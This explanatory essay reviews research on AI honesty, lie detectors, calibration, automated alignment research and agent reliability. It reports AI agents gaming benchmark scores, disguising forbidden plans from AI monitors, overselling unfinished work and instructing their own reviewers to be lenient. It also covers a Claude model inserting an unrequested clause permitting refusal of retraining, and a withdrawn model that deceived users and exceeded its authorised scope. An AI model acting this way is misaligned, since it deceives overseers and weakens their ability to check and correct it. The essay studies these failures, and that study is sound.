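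If honesty works the same way, training a model not to falsely claim it has read every file might mostly teach it to be honest about file reviews. Training it to explain why a false report does harm might work better, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which is a likely source of many false reports.

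Some evidence suggests that models can learn one standard of behaviour for graded tasks and another for everything else. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. The model learned to cheat enthusiastically, but it still refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet. It did these things only when a prompt said it would be graded and it could clearly see the grader. The essay contrasts this with a 2025 study by Evans and others, in which training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general.

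A company that tested honesty only in ordinary conversation might find a truthful model and never see how the same model reports on its work when a score is at stake. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often work only in a narrow range of situations. Wang and colleagues had more hopeful results, since training on car faults and similar cases reduced lies about quite different subjects. But the training still left 35% of answers dishonest even with the best prompt, and the models they used are now old.

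### Tendencies a model doesn't know about

Hendrycks warns that if companies select heavily for models that are both powerful and honest, they might end up with models that tend to seek power without knowing it. Such a model could sincerely say it had no plans to take over, and its honesty would make people more confident in a false answer.

It is hard to tell how much today's models know about their own tendencies. Wang and colleagues are unsure how much their Auditing model knew about its hidden aim, so they can't say what the highest possible score would be in that setting. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's values and found that asking "what does Claude think?" produced different answers from asking "what do you think?".

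Models seem to be better at reporting what they did than why they did it. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The experiment then failed, and consent to retraining stayed at zero. When Lundqvist pressed it, Claude admitted adding the clause without being asked, but it found no reason in its notes and could only guess at one. This is a single anecdote, but the admission was much more useful than the guess because it identified a line that Lundqvist could delete.

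This suggests a partial answer to Hendrycks. Auditors can ask about particular actions and work out the tendency from the answers. Even if a model can't accurately describe its own tendency to seek power, it might still report honestly each time it gave itself access it didn't need. Auditors who counted a few hundred such reports would easily see the pattern. However, this wouldn't reveal a tendency that the model has had no chance to act on, and Hendrycks is most worried about plans that a model carries out only once nobody can stop it.

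### Rewarding a model for passing a lie detector

The third use of the truth serum, judging a model's work during training, is the riskiest. If a company rewards a model whenever a lie detector finds nothing, the model can get the reward by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earns more reward, so the company could end up with a less honest model whose lies the detector no longer catches. Wang and colleagues didn't test this and are unsure whether such training would be practical.

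OpenAI's confessions are meant to avoid the problem by not penalising the model for what it confesses. But the company will presumably want to act on what it learns. If it penalises the misbehaviour that confessions reveal, the model will be worse off for being honest. It could instead fix the faulty task or grader that rewarded the misbehaviour, which would preserve the incentive to confess.

A more cautious approach is to keep at least one good detector out of training and use it only for audits. The company may miss some improvement in honesty, but it gets a measurement it can trust. This is probably a good trade while other ways of checking models are getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6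 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working more on tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

### Whether people would stop checking

Honest reports could also make people careless. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, and people check 60% of outputs and catch every error in the ones they check. Four errors get through. Now suppose the model learns to flag half of its errors and people check everything it flags, which leaves five unflagged errors. If people still check 60% of the unflagged outputs, only two errors get through. If they relax and check 20%, four get through, as before. If they stop checking unflagged outputs, all five get through.

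In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), the cognitive scientists Steyvers and Peters review research on how people respond to uncertainty. They report that people rely heavily on phrases such as "I'm not sure", but that language models seem to use them rarely. One possible reason is that companies train models to give answers people like, and people tend to dislike answers that express doubt. Steyvers and Peters think the absence of such phrases may lead people to trust models even more than the models' stated confidence would justify. People who don't know a subject may be especially easy to mislead, since even the length of an answer can sway them.

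This mostly favours honesty training, because a model that admits doubt gives people a reason to check. But the same habit makes people trust an answer more when it comes without a warning. Calibration alone doesn't solve this, because a model can be perfectly calibrated, like the rain forecaster in the first section, without helping people choose which answers to check. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Steyvers and Peters give a figure of 0.778 for how well the confidence of GPT-3.5, an old model, separated right answers from wrong ones on a multiple-choice test, using the same kind of measure as for the lie detectors above.

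The review doesn't measure whether people check less after months of working with a system that is usually right, which is the situation researchers at AI companies are in. A team can partly protect itself by checking a random sample of unflagged work, however good the system seems. If the team examines 100 random results and finds no flaws, the true rate of flaws is probably below 3%. But this works only if people can recognise a flaw when they look closely, and in alignment research they often can't.

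## Can alignment research done by AI be trusted, and is honesty what it lacks?

Automatic checks can sometimes catch flaws that people would miss. When a computer can score solutions to an alignment problem, AI agents can try hundreds of ideas, and people can keep the highest-scoring ones without relying on the agents' reports. Anthropic published two experiments of this kind in 2026, and the agents outscored human researchers in both. The more their success depended on having an automatic score, the less we can infer from it about the rest of alignment research.

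### Nine agents and one number

The first experiment studied, on a small scale, how people could train an AI that knows more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak language model to stand in for the people and a stronger one for the smarter AI. The weak model labeled examples, such as which of two chatbot replies was better, and got many wrong. The strong model then learned from these labels. Ideally, it would perform as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

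The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's score after weak teaching − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score after correct teaching − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to about 65%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to more than 79%.

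Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans were adjusting existing methods and the agents worked a combined 800 hours.

The agents had developed their methods on chatbot replies, and the results were weaker when the researchers tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding. One method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human figure. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

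The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, and it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and give it a figure of 78%, below another method on their list. So the best method may not have been tested on a production model.

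The agents also gamed the score. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, some worked out answers from the scores they received, and some repeated the same method until they got a better result by chance. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers caught the entries, partly through human inspection, and disqualified them.

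Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because success has a single objective measure. The researchers could calculate that measure only because they had the correct labels and had hidden them from the agents. People supervising a superhuman AI wouldn't have the correct labels. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good tests of them.

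### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on problems closer to those that AI companies face. They chose ten ways models misbehave and a small open model that showed each one. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours on each failure. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate program for scoring.

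Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, its overall score is zero.

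| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
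| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The three smallest gains were all on failures of truthfulness or calibration. This suggests that stopping a model from lying under pressure, as the MASK benchmark measures it, is easier than getting it to recognise what it doesn't know. But the pattern may not mean much, since each failure had its own benchmarks and the agents worked on five different small models.

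For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI invents scenarios to provoke it. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the result didn't carry over, so the quality of the score mattered too.

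#### Did the models lose ability?

The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. This check was too coarse to support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents fixed all ten failures without degrading capabilities. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a model's score could fall by 11 to 13 points before the method failed the check. Scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't show that capability is unchanged.

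Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but if the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand experiments. The results weren't fully independent, because some runs shared a base model and all used the same prompts, but some real loss seems likely. People worried about speeding up AI can be fairly comfortable with this kind of error, since the agents were making models better behaved and, if anything, slightly less useful.

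#### Did the agents beat the experts?

For the human comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on a relevant failure. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

However, the humans couldn't test an idea, see the result and try again, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which methods are compared. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average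 and the human ideas closed 20%, but Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods. They don't treat it as a direct contest. That division seems right, and it leaves people with the part of the work that is hardest to check.

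#### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

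This is the closest either experiment comes to AI aligning its successor, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge the outcome. It also dealt with only the ten listed failures, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover many more. The early version had already been trained on some alignment-related data, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of that training.

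#### Safeguards against dishonest agents

Chen and colleagues designed the experiment so they wouldn't have to trust the agents. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the secret benchmark.

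A final monitor read all the agents' transcripts and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. The true number could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that it may not do so with future models.

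Another version of the report has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The limit to "well-characterized" failures is important because some failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, so an agent has nothing to optimise. Others may appear only after days of work, so each test would be slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

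### Agents without a score

Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research, also from April 2026, covers work that has no such score. Greenblatt had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects with little supervision. The agents oversold incomplete work, avoided tests that might have exposed a flaw, and almost never said they might have done something badly. The skipped reversal-curse experiments were one of many examples.

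The natural remedy is to have a second AI review the work. Greenblatt found that this helps, but that the reviewers often believed misleading write-ups. They tended to miss cheating unless someone told them what kind to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a more lenient review.

In one case, several agents tried in parallel to raise a score, and one blatantly cheated. Greenblatt asked another agent to describe the different approaches and merge them. The agent didn't clearly mention the cheating, so Greenblatt wasted time having it tune a mixture that included the cheat. When asked, it immediately said there had been cheating. In another case, an agent built a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the steps. It showed Greenblatt a neat sample without comment, but identified the flaw immediately when asked if there were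 any issues.

These are failures of candour, and honesty training should help with them. OpenAI's confessions, described in the previous section, amount to asking Greenblatt's follow-up question every time. Greenblatt tried something similar by requiring an agent to say that it had thoroughly finished before it could stop, but the agent sometimes said this when it was false.

Reviewers who are usually right can still do harm if people use them to pick the best work. Suppose ten agents attempt a project. Eight make 50 units of progress and get a rating of 50. Two cheat, make 20 units and get a rating of 80. The reviewer has judged eight of the ten correctly, but anyone who picks the highest-rated attempt gets one of the cheats. Greenblatt reports a similar pattern, in which runs that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. Tailored prompts and reviews solved about 80% of one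 aspect of the problem and 50% of another, and Greenblatt expects them to work less well once agents are optimising against them.

Most of this evidence comes from one person's experience with two models, and the rest is other people's impressions. Greenblatt says the problems are probably more common and easier to see in work this difficult and unsupervised. It is often unclear whether an agent was misbehaving or just making a mistake. An AI company employee who replied to the post didn't dispute its particular claims, but described the agents as following simple habits rather than misleading people strategically or persistently. Greenblatt doesn't think they were sabotaging the work either.

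#### What has happened to Greenblatt's predictions

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, this behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. The predictions concern tasks as hard for the AI of that time as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better scores on an unchanged set of tasks can't confirm them.

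The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims to have finished a task, and Claude Fable 5.2 had a low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Both results are encouraging, but neither comes from the kind of long, open-ended project Greenblatt was describing. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, although this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Overall, "greatly reduced" looks more likely than "virtually disappeared".

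Greenblatt also expects similar behaviour to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where direct evidence is still scarce.

### Trying and failing

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, distinguishes two problems with handing alignment research to AI. The AI might not try very hard, because it cares more about appearing to succeed, or it might try hard but make innocent mistakes, because it isn't good enough at difficult alignment problems.

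Dai thinks the second problem, an AI that tries and fails, could be more serious because it is harder to see. People notice when an AI doesn't try, because it cuts corners on fairly easy tasks too, but one that tries and fails may do very well on everything people can check. Developers could fix the visible problem and end up with systems that seem well aligned but produce solutions to the hardest problems that only look good, both to people and to the systems themselves.

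Honesty can't fix this, since the system believes that its solution works. Evans and colleagues would call it honest but deluded. Suppose an AI again gives an alignment team 100 results, 40 of them flawed, and knows of 25 of the flaws because it cut corners. If it becomes perfectly honest and flags all 25, the share of unflagged results that are sound rises from 60% to 80%. On a harder problem, it might know of only five of the 40 flaws, and flagging all five would raise the share only to 63%.

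The remaining flaws would also be the worst ones, because neither the AI nor its reviewers would have noticed them. But honesty would let the team tell whether errors come from a lack of ability or from bad motives. If a system admits every shortcut it takes and its results are still wrong, the team knows the problem is ability.

Calibration is a better remedy than honesty alone, because an AI can be unsure of an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. If it said it was 50% confident in its hardest results, and about half of them were sound, the team would at least know not to rely on any one of them. But developers would have to test its calibration on problems with known answers, and its calibration might be much worse on problems without them.

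Redwood Research's forecast is compatible with both of Dai's problems. Greenblatt thinks AI may be heading for "Slopolis", where very capable systems produce poor work that looks good on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt says the systems might not realise that their work is poor, and that the cause could be mostly a lack of ability or mostly misalignment. If it is mostly a lack of ability, stronger models might fix the problem, as Byrnes expects. But to train models to do good alignment research, developers would still need some way to tell it from bad research.

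### Why people trusted the Riemann proof

Mathematicians recently accepted a huge piece of AI-assisted research without having to trust the AI. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that humans have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

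Nobody could read the proof, but the next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that it was correct. They used four conditions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog that warns against trusting AI-written Lean code without further tests. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof met each one:

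1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original contained malicious code, so the procedure would have protected mathematicians even if Claude had been trying to deceive them. The core of a proof checker is a small program that mechanically applies the rules of logic, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts with the fuzzy, statistical workings of an AI model. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others.

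Mathematicians knew the proof was right well before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports repeating the checks independently without finding an error. He also began writing an explanation for human readers, but by November 22 the explanation was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

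People still have to check which theorem a proof proves. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Xena blog's author counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. The proofs didn't depend on anyone's honesty, but an honest label on each file would have helped readers.

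A similar mismatch affected OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

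For alignment, the first of the four conditions is the hardest to meet. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it would mean for an AI not to be scheming, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though it remains unproved. Without such a statement, even a perfect checker would have nothing to check a proof against. A team could prove a simpler property instead, but people would have to judge whether it was the property they cared about. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make mistakes in this kind of fuzzy judgement.

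#### What remains of Demski's complaint

Lean makes it much harder to pass off circular proofs like the ones that frustrated Demski in early 2025. Its checker rejects steps that don't follow, and people can list every assumption a theorem depends on. Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false AI proofs from as late as September 2025. People who insist on a Lean version can still discard such proofs automatically, whether or not the model is honest.

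This fits Demski's point about quick tests. It also weakens the case for honesty research as a general remedy for slop, since building a checker is better where possible.

The complaint still applies to what Demski wanted to use mathematics for, which was to understand how AI systems reason. Lean could verify a proof that any AI meeting certain conditions will accept correction from its developers, but it couldn't show that a real language model meets those conditions. An AI could therefore write a flawless proof about the wrong kind of system, and its developers would need it to tell them candidly where the proof's assumptions might fail.

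### Whether success on checkable problems carries over

Wentworth expects AI to make impressive breakthroughs in fields where people can verify them, and the same systems to produce slop about alignment. His scenario of a company misled by its own AI depends on this combination.

Wentworth gives two main reasons. First, problems with hard-to-check answers differ systematically from those with easy-to-check answers, so skill at one may not carry over to the other. Second, graders of hard-to-check work have predictable biases, and training selects for outputs that appeal to those biases, which is close to Bowkis and colleagues' argument about training on human approval. He thinks this already shows in current systems, which do best in mathematics and programming contests and get sloppier as checking gets harder.

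The Riemann proof fits the first half of this forecast but provides little evidence about the second, because both Wentworth and someone who expected AI to become good at everything would have predicted a breakthrough in mathematics. Wentworth also suspects that really powerful AI will need another major change in how AI works, and says that extrapolating from today's systems would then make much less sense.

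Some people expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to make models good at other tasks too. They can point out that models already write well, though no program can verify good prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge ordinary writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback. Such training doesn't help with tasks on which the feedback is wrong.

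The agents' work on a problem with a score might be most useful indirectly, by helping with problems that don't have one. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AI to evaluate research that people can't easily grade. But in the April coding test, one of the two methods made the model worse, which shows that such a method can fail on a new subject.

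Researchers could test for this kind of failure without waiting for a superhuman AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the notes and code from partway through a research project that people have since completed, as long as the results are too recent to be in the agent's training data. They also propose having non-experts supervise the AI on tasks that only experts can judge, then having experts check the outcome. If researchers also asked the agent how confident it was and which parts it had skipped, they could separate the flaws it had hidden from those it had never noticed.

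## Would companies fix reliability anyway, and does fixing it speed deployment?

A business that pays for an AI agent doesn't want it to skip half the job and report success, so the company selling the agent has a reason to fix this even without help from safety researchers. If the company would fix it soon anyway, the researchers' help makes less difference, whether that help is good or bad overall. How much reliability speeds up deployment is a separate question. Someone could expect companies to fix everything themselves and still regret the result if it speeds up deployment.

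### Four ways to fix overselling

AI companies also want agents to automate research on making models more capable, and agents that oversell their work hinder this. Greenblatt expects that companies will have to solve much of this problem in capability research before AI can fully automate it. How they solve it matters a lot for safety, and Redwood Research describes four ways they might.

| How a company fixes overselling | Effect on safety research that is hard to check |
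|---|---|
| It gets good data and labels for capability tasks that are fairly easy to verify | May be small, except on work that resembles ordinary machine-learning research |
| It trains agents to be extremely good at raising easy-to-check metrics, and this makes up for their weaknesses elsewhere | None |
| It develops oversight methods for tasks on which people mostly agree about what good work is | Helps with some of it, but not nearly enough for people to defer to AI |
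| It relies on general methods that make good behaviour carry over to other kinds of task | Probably solves most or all of the problem, unless the AI is scheming |

The fourth route would leave outside honesty researchers with little to do except prepare for scheming. Greenblatt thinks very strong methods of this kind might help even with that, though the earlier evidence on whether alignment training carries over that well was mixed. He doesn't say how likely each route is. A company in a hurry will presumably take whichever route first makes its agents good enough for its own needs. The first two look easiest, because they don't require anyone to get better at judging hard-to-check work.

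Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". Somebody has to work out how to align AI that is far smarter than people. Greenblatt expects AI systems will have to do much of this confusing conceptual work by themselves, but few customers are asking for such work.

A partial fix could leave safety research further behind capability research. Greenblatt thinks overselling currently hurts safety research only modestly more than capability research, but expects the gap to grow as companies fix the parts that cost them money. Suppose overselling wastes 30% of the effort in capability research and 40% in safety research, and a commercial fix cuts these figures to 5% and 35%. Both kinds of research would speed up, but what safety researchers get from each hour of work would fall from about 86% of what capability researchers get to about 68%.

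Commercial fixes might also hide the problem. Companies choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave with customers. This favours honest models, but equally favours models that cheat in training and behave well afterwards, as a scheming model might. A company could also train its agents directly on customers' tasks. Greenblatt worries that this would teach the agents to care, over longer and longer periods, about whether anyone ever notices a trick.

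### What companies have fixed so far

Companies have improved some kinds of reliability much more than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but an overall reliability score rose only slightly. The score combines how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changes such as rephrased instructions, and how well its confidence predicts success.

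The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how consistency is defined. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the maximum, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent could improve from always failing to usually succeeding and still get a lower consistency score.

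The separate measures are more informative. Calibration improved noticeably and agents broke fewer rules, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that companies deliberately trained for both. But newer models weren't consistently better at being more confident when right than when wrong. This ability improved on the customer service tasks but stayed about the same on the general ones, and it declined in some of the latest models there. An alignment team needs models with this ability to sort sound results from flawed ones, so companies haven't yet supplied the part of calibration that would help such a team most.

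Published research gives a rougher idea of what companies neglect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from five AI companies and six universities up to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with a group of high-stakes topics that included confabulation, persuasion, and medical and financial uses. The paper argues that companies have little reason to publish findings that could hurt their sales. But the figure for universities, which don't have products to protect, was only 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. The paper also points out that outsiders lack data on how people use these systems, and a count of papers misses whatever companies do privately.

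### Whether unreliability holds back deployment

People who build AI agents regard reliability as an obstacle. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in pilot or full use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Reliability was the main development challenge. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose regulatory compliance, and 3% chose governance.

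Yet all these agents were already in use. Their builders had coped with unreliability by limiting what the agents could do. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Some could read a company's systems and write bug reports but couldn't change anything. About half mainly served the company's own employees, where mistakes did less harm and someone could catch them quickly.

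This suggests that unreliability limits how much agents do alone more than whether companies use them at all. If so, a small improvement in reliability could let agents do much more work alone. Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance that something goes wrong before a person checks the work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can take about ten steps between checks. At 99.9% it can take about 105, so the same employee could supervise roughly ten times as much work. However, the study may understate how often unreliability prevents deployment, because it couldn't include agents that companies abandoned before the pilot stage.

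Builders can't always get this improvement by switching to a better model. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because new ones broke their workflows. Software developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) also reported trouble with model updates and with tests that didn't reliably show whether an agent was working.

Ordinary users put up with a lot of unreliability. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 49,000 software developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. Rabanser and colleagues explain that coding assistants spread anyway because a person reviews the code before it takes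 effect, a safeguard that unattended agents lack.

In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI to interview Claude users about their hopes and fears (*What 81,000 people*). Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7% according to heise online's *AI Use*. But these people were using Claude despite the concern, and the interviews missed anyone whom errors had put off entirely.

### Is there any evidence of cause and effect?

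None of these surveys can show that better reliability would increase deployment. Developers might be using AI more because it has become more capable or cheaper, or because their employers expect it.

One experiment tested whether seeing more failures causes people to value an AI tool less, though only for individuals and small sums. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. They randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

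Seeing more errors made people only slightly less willing to pay for the tool. At face value, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents, a difference of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. A company choosing an agent might react more strongly because it can test the agent for months and has more to lose.

Field experiments usually vary something other than the AI's reliability. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), for example, compared Alibaba customer service staff who received an AI assistant with staff who didn't, so it measured the effect of having an assistant, not of having a more reliable one. To measure the effect of reliability, a company could give randomly chosen teams versions of the same agent that differ only in how often they fail, but none of these studies did this.

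Economic theory suggests that honesty, as well as raw reliability, could matter for deployment. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The pylons are tasks the AI knows how to do, and it is most likely to fail on the long spans between them. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walker's distance is on long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Benchmarks that average over spans can therefore make an AI system seem more reliable than it is.

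Suppose a walker will accept an average span of up to 6 metres. If the walker can't see the pylons, it makes sense to stay off the bridge. If the AI is calibrated task by task, the walker can see the pylons, and it makes sense to cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. The table extends the example to less cautious walkers.

| Longest span the user accepts | Tasks given to the AI if the user can't see the gaps | Tasks given to the AI if the user can see them |
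|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | 0% | 20% |
| 7 metres | 100% | 20% |
| 9 metres | 100% | 100% |

Calibration brings in cautious users who would otherwise stay away, but it also makes moderately cautious users cut back by revealing risks they didn't realise they were taking. Its overall effect on deployment depends on the number of users of each kind. Businesses that stop their agents every ten steps are probably closer to the first row.

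Making the AI more capable affects the cautious user more than improving its calibration does. If a developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4. The cautious user, who had stayed off the bridge, now gives the AI every task, compared with 20% of tasks after better calibration alone. This is only a model, but it suggests that improving calibration may speed up deployment less than getting more tasks right.

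There is even less evidence about racing. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that investors' confidence in AI depends heavily on the promise of agents that run around the clock, and that OpenAI is trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. Both give companies a strong reason to make agents reliable enough to leave alone. The resulting revenue would plausibly pay for bigger models and more competition, as Byrnes and Bushnaq fear, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The earlier timing calculation can't settle the matter either without an estimate of how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive.

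### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. The model also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

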